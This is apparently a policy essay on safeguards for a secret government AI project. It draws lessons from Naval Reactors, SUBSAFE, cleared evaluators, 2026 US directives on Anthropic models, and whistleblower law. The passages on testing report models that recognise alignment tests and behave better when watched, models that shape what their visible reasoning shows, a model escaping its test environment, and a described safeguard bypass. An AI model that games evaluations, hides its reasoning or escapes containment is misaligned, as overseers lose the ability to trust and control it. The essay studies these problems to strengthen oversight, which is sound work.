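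According to GAO, in 1991 teams of four to six senior headquarters staff examined each training reactor every two years. They questioned the operators, inspected equipment and ran emergency drills. Ships' crews face similar examinations from a board that works for the fleet commanders. A crew that fails must retrain and pass before it returns to normal operations. The examiners are independent of the ship, but they made their careers in the same program.

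Naval Reactors engineers who object to a technical recommendation put their reasons in writing, and the objection goes to the director with the recommendation. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia cited this practice as an example for NASA, where engineers' worries about the shuttle's damaged wing had not reached the people in charge. The board noted that Naval Reactors expects managers to look for weaknesses themselves when nobody disagrees. Naval Reactors had also taught more than 5,000 of its people about the earlier Challenger accident. Still, internal channels have not satisfied everyone. Years before the complaints about Knolls, GAO (1980) investigated 17 allegations by two former instructors at a training reactor in Connecticut, including leaking valves and exposure to asbestos.

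### SUBSAFE and the loss of USS Thresher

On April 10, 1963, the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep-diving test off New England, killing all 129 people aboard. The Navy concluded that a seawater pipe had probably burst and that the spray had caused an electrical failure, which shut down the reactor. Without propulsion, the crew had to force the water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but ice probably blocked the air lines. Before the voyage, the shipyard had tested 145 of the submarine's brazed pipe joints with ultrasound, found about 14 percent of them substandard, and left the rest untested.

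The Navy responded with SUBSAFE, a program that covers the parts of a submarine that keep the sea out and the parts that bring the submarine back to the surface after flooding. The shipyard must hold written proof of what each part is made of, who installed it and how it performed in tests. Without that proof, the Navy will not certify the submarine, even if everyone believes the part is sound. Managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a technical standard unless separate groups of engineers and safety auditors also agree.

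Between 1915 and 1963 the Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. Since then it has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in 1968 with 99 men. The Navy had postponed some of Scorpion's SUBSAFE work, and it has never lost a submarine with full SUBSAFE certification. Better designs and navigation must account for some of the improvement.

SUBSAFE protects the hull and belongs to the Navy's ship engineering command, while Naval Reactors is responsible for the reactor. Keeping their records separate matters when judging the claim that Naval Reactors has never had a reactor accident. Thresher's reactor did not melt or leak fuel, so the loss of the submarine does not count as one. But the reactor shut down when the crew most needed power, and Naval Reactors later introduced a faster way to restart a reactor at sea. An AI program could similarly report that its model had never malfunctioned,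 even if the model had shut down in an emergency, as designed, and left its users helpless.

Test records can also be falsified. Elaine Thomas, a metallurgist at a foundry in Washington state, faked strength tests on steel castings for submarine hulls for about three decades. The Navy's audits missed it, and a colleague discovered the altered records in 2017. No hull is known to have failed because of the castings. If the test records for an AI model were falsified, there would be no physical part to retest.

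### What outsiders cannot check

Most of the favorable evidence about Naval Reactors' safety record comes from the office itself. Its staff write the annual reports on radiation doses and radioactive releases, and the director approves them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used to survey the harbors independently, and its results agreed with the Navy's, but its most recent reports date from 2005, according to Mueller and colleagues. State officials have also done some monitoring. The NRC has reviewed reactor designs for the office, and GAO found that the NRC's comments led to changes, but the director decides whether to request a review.

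The office's treatment of injury claims shows why this matters. In 2020 the office found that its table of radiation claims had omitted 73 claims by former sailors, 43 of them successful, because the Department of Veterans Affairs had supplied incomplete data. Since 2023 the office has left new claims by veterans out of the table because it considers the awards unscientific. In 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 such claims and won 128, compared with 73 awards in the entire table. The office may well be right about the science, since 89 percent of these claims involved lifetime doses below 1 rem, and it discloses the numbers in a footnote. But an independent body would probably have kept the claims in the table and explained its doubts about them.

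The program's own checks can miss dishonesty for years. In February 2014 the Navy announced that instructors at its nuclear training site near Charleston, South Carolina, had cheated on the written examination that qualified them to supervise training reactors. The investigation found that they had shared answers for at least seven years, and the Navy moved to expel at least 34 sailors. Years of audits and examinations had not caught the cheating. The reporting system worked once a sailor who had been offered the answers used it, and Admiral Richardson made the case public within days. In 2007 the Navy also found that sailors on the submarine USS Hampton had skipped checks on the reactor's cooling water and forged the records.

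A powerful director is also hard to check. Rickover ran Naval Reactors for more than 33 years with strong support in Congress. In 1985 the navy secretary censured him for accepting more than $67,000 in gifts from General Dynamics, one of the companies that built his submarines.

### How far one case can reach

Naval Reactors is one program, so its record alone cannot show which of its methods mattered or whether they would work elsewhere. Comparisons with other reactor programs help a little. The Soviet navy used the same physics in equal secrecy, and reactor accidents killed people on its submarines in 1961, 1968 and 1985. In January 1961 a small US Army reactor in Idaho exploded and killed its three operators after one of them pulled a control rod out too far. Good physics was clearly not enough to prevent accidents. Rickover's training and standards probably explain some of the difference,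 but they cannot explain all of it, because the Soviet program also had poorer equipment and was rushing to catch up.

The office has other advantages that an AI project would lack. It has one customer, the Navy, and no commercial rival releasing a new reactor every few months. Its technology also changes slowly. The office tried a reactor cooled by liquid metal in the 1950s, then settled on pressurized water, which it still uses. Naval Sea Systems Command counts 33 core designs in the program's first 75 years. A core in the newest attack submarines should last the ship's entire 33-year life.

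Rickover's methods can suit a new technology. He took Nautilus to sea in less than seven years, with materials and parts that his engineers had to invent. But physicists already understood chain reactions, and his staff could calculate how much heat a core would produce. AI developers have no comparable way to predict whether a model will deceive.

### Safety features for a secret AI project

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) draws on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance to propose seven safeguards for a project in which the US government took control of AGI development. It does not argue for or against such a project. Nobody has tried the full set, so the comparison with Naval Reactors is useful mainly for showing which safeguards have worked.

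| Proposed feature | Naval Reactors counterpart | What the AI version still needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rapid reporting of dangers and a channel for dissent | Incident reports and written objections that reach the director | Tests that reliably detect the dangers to report |
| Power to pause, with proof of safety at set stages | Technicians who stop unsafe work; crews that must pass examinations | Agreed danger levels and a way to prove that a powerful model is safe |
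| An expert board that can refuse to allow a training run | None; the director decides | Evidence that the board can judge, and agreement on who is an expert |
| Internal auditors and a separate team that estimates risk | Several layers of auditors | A sound method for estimating the chance of catastrophe |
| A division that tracks rivals and plans for crises | Emergency drills only | Mainly good intelligence and diplomacy |
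| Research on verifying international limits on AI | None | Devices that can tell permitted computing from forbidden computing |
| Limits on research done by AI systems | None; a reactor cannot design its successor | A way for people to check work that AI does much faster than they can |

The reporting channels could begin at once because they depend mostly on management. Hastings-Woodhouse would require reports at regular intervals, whenever the computing power behind a model grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed ability. For emergencies, she suggests copying the government's CRITIC system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A representative could speak for anyone who wanted to stay anonymous, and a panel from outside the objector's chain of command would settle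 technical disputes. The panel goes further than Naval Reactors' written objections because the director would no longer be the only judge.

Any member of the technical staff could also halt a training run, much as a Navy technician can stop unsafe work. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, to limit sabotage by someone posing as a worried engineer. The official who carried out the halt would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to change the official's mind, a risk that reactors don't pose.

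The two designs differ most in who decides. Rickover believed that unless one person was answerable for a failure, nobody really was. Hastings-Woodhouse would have Congress create a civilian board of technical experts that could refuse a large training run or the use of a new model inside the project. The most consequential decisions would need more than a simple majority. A board can spread blame so widely that no one feels responsible, but a single director who wants to win a race could overrule every warning. Naval Reactors has avoided that danger partly because its directors were cautious, and a law cannot guarantee a cautious director. A secret AI project would be safer with one person answerable for the work and a separate board that could stop it.

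At each stage, the technical staff would have to give the board a safety case to judge, meaning a structured argument, with evidence, that going further was safe. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. Researchers have not agreed on which abilities should trigger a halt, and a model, unlike a reactor, may behave differently when it is being examined.

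Hastings-Woodhouse concludes that a project following her rules would probably have to pause until the science caught up. Its leaders would be under pressure to lower the standard instead, particularly if they believed China was close behind. Manhattan Project scientists later thought that exaggerated fears of German progress had made them less careful. She therefore wants the people who assess rivals' progress to be separate from the people building the models, who might otherwise exaggerate the threat to justify going faster.

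## Testing AI models with cleared evaluators

A board with the power to halt a secret AI project would need evidence from people who had tested the model themselves. Customers, academics and hackers supply such evidence about commercial models. For a classified model, it would have to come from cleared evaluators, who are people or organizations with the security clearances to test its capabilities and safety in secret. How much they find depends on their skill and on what the program lets them do.

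### What an evaluator must be able to do

Evaluators should choose their own tests, because a program that picks them can leave out whatever its model does badly.

Cleared evaluators also need the model without its safeguards, so that they can test its capabilities separately from how well the safeguards work. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block some questions and answers. A tester who gets a refusal cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability to help or the safeguards blocked the answer, and a spy who stole the weights could remove the refusals with a little more training.

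Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and evaluators should be able to read these steps. They may include reasoning about whether to take a forbidden shortcut. The training history is also useful because it shows what behavior the developers rewarded and whether the test questions were in the training data.

Evaluators must be able to report their findings without going through the program's managers. The Navy's cost analysts had the right figures on the A-12, but their superiors did not act on them. An evaluator's full findings should go to the agency head, the inspector general and the congressional committees at the same time, so that nobody can soften them first.

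A serious finding should at least temporarily stop the program from putting the model into use. The evaluator need not make the final decision, but without a hold, the program could start using the model while the finding was still in dispute.

### The Drell panel

Outside scientists with clearances have found serious dangers in secret technology before. In 1990 the House Armed Services Committee asked three physicists to review the safety of American nuclear weapons. Sidney Drell of Stanford University led the panel. The other members were John Foster, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Charles Townes, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work that led to the laser. All three had advised the government on secret matters for decades, but none had a weapons budget or production schedule to protect.

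The committee published an unclassified version of its report that December. Better computer models had shown that an accident was more likely to cause a nuclear explosion in some warheads than experts had believed. Only about half of the weapons had modern protection against stray electric current, and about a quarter used an explosive that fire or impact is very unlikely to set off. The committee was especially worried about the Navy's new Trident II missile. Its warheads contained a more sensitive explosive, which weighs less for the same power, and they surrounded a rocket motor whose propellant could also detonate. An accident while loading the missile could have scattered plutonium around a port.

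Insiders already knew much of this. Engineers at the weapons laboratories had done the calculations, and some had argued for safer designs since the 1970s. In June 1990, before the panel finished, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney had removed one type of short-range missile from bombers on alert. The panel's main contribution was to judge the insiders' claims and take them to a committee that could publish them.

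But it could not make the Navy act on them. The Navy changed how it loaded the Trident missiles but kept the sensitive explosive in their most powerful warhead. A refurbishment that reached production in 2021 installed new explosive of the same type.

A panel like Drell's could examine a secret AI program, but an AI model, unlike a warhead, may behave differently when it is being tested.

### Models that suspect a test

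The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, described this problem in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one test, it examined alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intended, in a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered that it might be in an alignment test in 96 percent of cases.

A model can consider this possibility and still behave as it would anywhere else. But the figure makes that hard to check, because testers would want to compare runs in which the model was suspicious with runs in which it was not. At that rate, only 40 of 1,000 runs would show no signs of suspicion. If the model misbehaved in 1% of unsuspecting runs, testers would have about a two-in-three chance of seeing no misbehavior in those 40.

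Reading the model's reasoning is also becoming less reliable. The institute found that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked. It concluded that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

One of those methods is to examine a model's internals, the numbers it computes between receiving a question and answering it. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers found patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 that were linked to recognizing artificial situations. When they suppressed some of these patterns, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behavior depended on recognizing the test. Suppressing a pattern may also disturb other behavior, so the result is not conclusive.

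This kind of experiment requires more access than ordinary customers have. Evaluators need either the model's weights or engineers inside the program who will carry out their instructions and hand over the raw results. Records of the model's everyday work in the agency, where there are fewer signs of a test, would also help.

### The American review since June 2026

The benchmark under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not test for deception.

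Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* pointed out that developers may decline to give the government early access but can't opt out of the assessment. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark, and can't decline the label even if it declines the program.

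David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, welcomed the 30-day limit on early access because companies could take part without delaying their releases. Thirty days is probably enough for hacking tests, but it leaves little time to study how a model was trained, look for deception and repeat the tests after the developer makes changes.

In August the NSA's deputy director said that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. Wider access would let the agency compare models from different companies and notice when unrelated systems shared a fault. But the NSA is also a customer trying to get commercial models onto its own secret networks, and its work includes hacking foreign computers, so it may value an ability that a safety evaluator would consider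 dangerous.

### The June 12 directive

The government took its most forceful known action outside the voluntary review. On June 12, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department ordered the company to keep Fable 5 and a more restricted model, Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It cut off everyone because it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented".

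The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Officials gave the company only verbal evidence of a way around Fable's safeguards. As Anthropic understood it, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. Before the release, the US government, the UK institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal way around them.

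Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem. Officials later described the finding as narrow, which supports the company's account, but outsiders cannot judge the government's reasons without seeing its evidence. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, provided a statute set out a transparent and fair process based on technical facts.

A customer sued over the suspension. The government first let a group of American organizations that operate or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored general access the next day. The public learned the results of CAISI's tests from Anthropic, which said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that CAISI's researchers had found the new safeguards "extraordinarily strong".

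Anthropic also proposed a scale for scoring such bypasses, according to SecurityBrief US, based on how much capability a bypass adds, how broad that capability is, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could discover it. If the scale had existed in June, the Commerce Department could have recorded a score and Anthropic could have disputed it.

Requests have been hard to tell from orders in other cases too. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* described a government decision to restrict access to GPT-5.6, although its headline presented the limit as OpenAI's own. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that by early August lawmakers were calling the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc".

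According to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026), the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than officials have disclosed, and the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". VandeHei compared the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime" but did not identify the models or explain what was wrong with them.

### The encryption findings

The best-documented case began when Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google warned the NSA and CAISI that they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help to unlock encryption. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve in a reasonable time. The companies had not cracked encryption, but they thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. VandeHei dates these private discussions to the summer.

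The US administration asked AI companies to pause AI-powered cryptography work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China would steal it. Two anonymous sources in a Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), said that Anthropic had held back since October, that Google's cryptography research had practically stopped in November, and that OpenAI had also paused. The NSA was also considering whether to require clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and to demand a "first look" at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

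On December 2 the NSA, the White House cyber office and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" but urged companies to upgrade quickly. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses had always existed and did not affect the newer government standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries.

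On December 8, the NSA responded to the reports of a pause by telling Axios that it was "not slowing down advances in technology" but working with the companies against foreign spies who were targeting their models, research and staff (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). The agency did not say whether it had asked anyone to pause or narrow cryptography research (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*). The denial and the reports could both be true if the pause affected only cryptography research.

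### The case for competence and the case for doubt

On the available evidence, the government handled the findings fairly well. The companies reported the weaknesses promptly, and the findings stayed secret for months. Owners of vulnerable systems then received a warning and instructions that did not explain how to exploit the weaknesses. The NSA issued its warning sooner than even the companies had expected, according to VandeHei, who considered the whole response "smart, proactive thinking". The agency also employs many mathematicians who can judge such a discovery. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the government was right to decide who sees this kind of work.

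Britain's cybersecurity agency, which American officials had briefed, confirmed the main claim, that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). This is useful evidence, but the agency is part of GCHQ, the NSA's closest foreign partner, so it is hardly independent.

Cybersecurity expert Christopher Soghoian argues for doubt in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (2026). He writes that the cryptographers who know the details are sworn to secrecy and could lose access to the most important event in their field if they spoke. Others have had to guess. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, an internet company the government had briefed, advised people to assume that both main kinds of encryption used on the web were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the NSA's guidance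 that the weakness might concern only one of them. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, thought people were reading too much into the warnings. Specialists interviewed for *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to move quickly to new algorithms.

Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses, which only people with access to its classified information can answer. The agency protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones, so it could have gained from leaving the weaknesses in place.

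An older case supports both sides. In the 1970s the NSA secretly influenced the design of the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and businesses used for decades, and critics suspected that it had planted a weakness. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful new attack and found that the standard resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 one of the standard's designers at IBM confirmed that his team had known of the attack twenty years earlier and had kept it secret after talking to the NSA. The secret work had protected the public in this respect, but the agency had also favored a key short enough for a purpose-built machine to break in under three days in 1998. It took outsiders about fifteen years to begin to work out which of the agency's advice had been good.

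The pause in AI research also has drawbacks. One of Reuters' sources said that Anthropic had lost nearly two months, and some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Some foreign cryptographers could lose the right to read their own work if it is classified. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's warning that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

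The evidence of the NSA's competence concerns cryptography, which the agency has studied since it was founded. We can infer little from it about how well the agency would recognize a deceptive model, and nothing about whether officials were right to hold back the other models. Three cleared scientists with no stake in the decisions could read the files on those models and state publicly whether the reasons were sound, without naming any algorithms.

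### What the British institute publishes

An official evaluator can publish detailed results, as the UK AI Security Institute did on December 1 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network, without help, in every run they completed. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168.

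The institute also reported that the models' safeguards were off and nobody was defending the network, but that it had hardened the network and had not deliberately planted a way in. It admitted that a setup mistake had given the models more access at the start than it intended. Readers can therefore see why the result is alarming and why a real, defended company might resist such an attack better.

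The public learned of the US government's test of Anthropic's Mythos on classified systems through a single remark by Senator Warner. The British report gives far more detail, and because the network it describes was simulated, the report exposed no real company to attack.

The comparison somewhat favors the British institute, because it was testing commercial models whose developers had agreed to cooperate. A report on a classified model would have to omit more. But most of the useful information in the institute's report is about the test, and a secret program could publish much of that without describing how its model works.

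### Comparing the candidates

No existing body meets all the requirements for evaluating a secret model.

| Evaluator | Chooses the tests | Access to the model | Reports past the program's managers | Can trigger a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NSA | Yes, but the order covers only cyber capability | Early access if the developer agrees; no stated right to training records | Not if the program is its own | No power under the order; companies have reportedly paused at its request |
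| CAISI | Within its agreements with developers | Has tested models without some safeguards | Yes, for a program outside the Commerce Department | No |
| National laboratories | Yes, for nuclear risks | Could run models on their own classified computers | Yes for warheads, by law; no such rule for AI | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes, for models it receives | Has tested models without safeguards | Yes, to British ministers and the public | No |
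| Private evaluators with clearances | By contract | By contract, sometimes including reasoning | Only if the contract allows it | No |

**The NSA** would be the best choice for testing hacking and code-breaking. VandeHei calls it the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test top models. That is probably too strong, because in 2025 CAISI found two serious weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that an attacker could combine to take control of a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed them within a day. The NSA's main drawback is that it would often be judging models it wanted to use.

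CAISI has experience with a wider range of tests and has no spying mission of its own. But its staff reportedly now answer informally to a White House office, and it depends on developers' cooperation. It would need a legal right to enter a Pentagon or CIA compartment to test a model there.

**The national laboratories** have cleared scientists and classified supercomputers, which would give auditors somewhere to run a secret model. Government nuclear specialists have worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test its models' knowledge of nuclear weapons. The weapons laboratories' review process is also worth copying. Los Alamos and Livermore review each other's warheads, and their directors must assess the stockpile's safety and reliability every year. The law requires the defense and energy secretaries to pass these assessments to the president unchanged, and the president to forward them to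 Congress. However, the laboratories also build AI systems for the Energy Department, so no laboratory should be the sole judge of another's model.

**The UK institute** is the most open of the five and is independent of American agencies, but it is foreign. The June 12 directive, as Anthropic described it, would have shut out the British testers who had just helped examine Fable's safeguards. The American and British governments have shared nuclear weapons secrets under a treaty since 1958, so they could make a similar arrangement for AI.

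**Private evaluators** include some of the leading specialists in deceptive behavior by AI models, but the developer controls their access and sometimes their reports. When the nonprofit METR examined GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let it read the model's reasoning and answered questions about its training, but OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve what METR published. In a secret program, an agency could also end evaluators' work by withdrawing their security clearance.

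The most promising arrangement would have the NSA test the models' cyber capability, while CAISI and cleared private specialists test them for deception on the laboratories' computers. A small outside panel like Drell's could check their work and report to Congress.

Congress would also have to create a power to suspend a model. It could let the evaluators impose a two-week hold whenever a model did something on a list written in advance, such as deceiving its operators or escaping from a test environment. The evaluators would have to give the developer their evidence in writing, and only a named senior official could lift the hold early, with a written order. Under that rule, Anthropic would have received the government's evidence on June 12, along with a date by which officials had to justify the suspension or end it.

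## Protecting insiders who report safety problems

Cleared evaluators can judge only what a program's managers let them see. If the managers hide a failed test, the only people who know may be those who ran it. Outsiders find many of the faults in commercial models, as a researcher did when Kimi K3 escaped its testing environment. Nobody outside a classified program can do this, and compartments reduce the number of insiders who see a problem. Suppose that each person who sees a danger has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, regardless of what the others do. If 100 people see it, somebody will almost certainly report it, but the chance falls to about 23 percent if only five do.

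Those five also risk more than an engineer at an ordinary company. They could go to prison for describing the problem to a reporter, so they need a lawful way to report it.

### The complaint to an inspector general

Congress created the main route in 1998, in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act. Intelligence employees and contractors can use it to bring an "urgent concern" to Congress through an inspector general. The U.S. Code defines three kinds:

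- a serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or deficiency in an intelligence activity
- a false statement to Congress, or deliberately withholding an important fact from it
- reprisal against someone for reporting an urgent concern

Differences of opinion about public policy do not count. An engineer who thought the agency was building models too quickly would probably not qualify, but one who could point to a missing test result would have a good case.

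NSA staff and contractors can complain to the inspector general of the Defense Department or of the intelligence community, according to PolicyRisk's *Additional Provisions with Respect to Inspectors General of the Intelligence Community*, which reproduces the current statute. The inspector general who receives the complaint has 14 days to decide whether it appears credible and then sends it to the agency head, who has seven days to forward it to the congressional intelligence committees.

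Until December 2024, the 14-day period began when the inspector general received the complaint. Under a law that the Senate Intelligence Committee has posted, it now begins when the employee confirms an intention to report to Congress, so someone who files a complaint and simply waits may never trigger it. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of Procedures for Reporting Urgent Concerns Pursuant to the ICWPA* describes the older rule, so an employee who relied on it could make this mistake.

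The 2024 law also made it safer to report problems. Former employees can now report what they saw on the job. People who give classified information to an inspector general through approved secure channels do not violate their nondisclosure agreements or the secrecy laws, even if they were not cleared to see it. This would protect an engineer who accidentally saw another compartment's test results and reported them this way.

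### When an agency head refuses

An employee may go directly to the intelligence committees if the inspector general does not find the complaint credible or passes it on inaccurately. If the inspector general finds the complaint credible but the agency head holds it back, the employee may tell the committees only that a complaint exists and when it was filed. The inspector general of the intelligence community can tell the committees about an unresolved dispute with the director of national intelligence. Courts cannot enforce the deadlines, because the statute rules out judicial review.

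Even employees who may go directly to the committees must first notify the agency head, through the inspector general, and get instructions on how to contact the committees securely. Current law sets no deadline for providing the instructions. In May 2025 someone filed a complaint about Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, whose office was responsible for those instructions. The complaint did not reach congressional leaders until the following February, and the two sides disputed who had caused the delay. The inspector general's office had not found the allegations credible, and Gabbard's office called the complaint baseless.

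According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, Section 306 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal 2027 would require inspectors general to provide the security guidance within seven days of learning that a whistleblower intends to contact the committees. That would close one gap, but the agency head could still refuse to forward a credible complaint.

### Who has protection from reprisal

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 did not ban reprisals, despite its name. President Obama banned them for intelligence employees in 2012, and Congress put the ban into law in 2014 and extended it to contractors in 2018. The ban does not protect people who knowingly make false complaints. A whistleblower's options after a reprisal depend on their employer.

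| Worker | Where to complain about reprisal | Access to a court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employee of the NSA or CIA, or of one of their contractors | The agency's inspector general, then possibly a panel of three inspectors general | No ordinary right to sue |
| Defense Department employee outside the intelligence agencies | The Office of Special Counsel and a board that hears civil servants' appeals | Yes, on appeal from the board |
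| Employee of a defense contractor outside intelligence work | The Defense Department's inspector general | Yes, if the department denies relief or does not act within 210 days |
| AI company employee with no government contract | Depends on the state and the kind of wrongdoing | Sometimes |

The panel of inspectors general can recommend that the agency give the person their job back or reconsider a lost clearance. The agency head has 90 days to respond and may reject the recommendation.

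An agency can also end someone's career in secret work by revoking their security clearance. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the civil service appeals board could not review the merits of a clearance decision. Congress has since banned revoking clearances as a reprisal and allowed damages of up to $300,000, but the decision stays within the executive branch.

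Staff of AI companies may not fit any of these categories. A company that volunteers its model for review under Executive Order 14409 may not be an NSA contractor. Its engineers could still lawfully take classified information to an inspector general, because the 2024 law covers any "individual". But the ban on reprisals might not stop the company from firing them for it.

### Thomas Drake and the Trailblazer complaint

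In September 2002 three recently retired NSA employees, William Binney, Kirk Wiebe and Edward Loomis, complained to the Defense Department's inspector general about Trailblazer, the agency's failing data system. Diane Roark, who had followed the program as a House Intelligence Committee staffer, joined them. Thomas Drake, still a senior NSA official, gave the inspector general's auditors information in confidence. Their report supported much of the complaint.

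Drake later contacted a reporter at the *Baltimore Sun*, who wrote about waste at the NSA. He has always said that he gave her nothing classified. In 2007, FBI agents looking for the source of the *New York Times* story on warrantless surveillance searched the homes of Drake and all four people who had signed the complaint.

Prosecutors charged only Drake. In April 2010 they accused him of illegally keeping secret documents, obstructing justice and lying to the FBI, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. J. William Leonard, the former head of the Information Security Oversight Office, considered one of the documents harmless. In June 2011, days before the trial, the government dropped all ten charges. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor, exceeding his authorized use of a computer, and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. The judge criticized the government for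 leaving him under threat for so long. By then Drake had lost his career and was working in an Apple store.

Drake had also spoken to a reporter, so his case does not prove that the government prosecuted him for using the lawful route. But the searches of the other complainants' homes gave people inside the NSA reason to doubt that the route was safe. John Crane, a former senior official in the inspector general's office, later alleged that colleagues had revealed Drake's identity to the Justice Department and improperly destroyed records that could have helped his defense.

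Section 608 of the Senate's 2027 bill would require an intelligence agency to tell the intelligence committees when it refers a current or former employee to the Justice Department for possible prosecution. The committees could then ask whether the person had recently made a complaint.

### The 2019 complaint about Ukraine

On August 12, 2019, a CIA officer filed a complaint about President Trump's request that Ukraine's president investigate Joe Biden, a likely opponent in the next election. Michael Atkinson, the inspector general of the intelligence community, found the complaint credible and urgent and sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting director of national intelligence, on August 26. Maguire had until September 2 to forward it to Congress.

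Maguire consulted the White House and the Justice Department instead. The department's lawyers concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, because the president's conduct was not an intelligence activity within the director's authority, so Maguire withheld it. On September 9 Atkinson told the intelligence committees that the complaint existed, without describing it. The House committee's chairman issued a subpoena, and newspapers soon reported the dispute. The committees received the complaint on September 25, 44 days after the officer had filed it and 23 days after the deadline. The public could read most of it the next day.

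Maguire had no clear legal precedent for handling a complaint about the president. But the delay ended only after Atkinson had alerted Congress and the press had taken an interest. In a compartmented AI program, reporters might never hear of the dispute. The House impeached Trump that December, and the Senate acquitted him in February 2020. Trump removed Atkinson two months later.

The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions* reports that Congress responded to uncertainty over who decides what counts as an urgent concern by giving inspectors general sole authority within the executive branch to decide, starting in 2022. That year Congress also extended the definition for the intelligence community's inspector general to cover intelligence activities across the federal government. These changes address most of the Justice Department's 2019 argument,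 but no court can make an agency head comply.

### Bills and laws for AI company staff

Staff of private AI companies have raised similar concerns about retaliation. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign an agreement never to disparage the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Most whistleblower laws would not have helped them, because those laws protect reports of illegal conduct, and much dangerous AI work is legal.

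The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers. Workers whose company retaliated could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists the National Whistleblower Center among 22 groups that back the bill.

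The bill was still in committee in June 2026, when Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. Sayidali and colleagues prefer the amendment because it also covers contractors. The amendment does not appear to have become law by early December.

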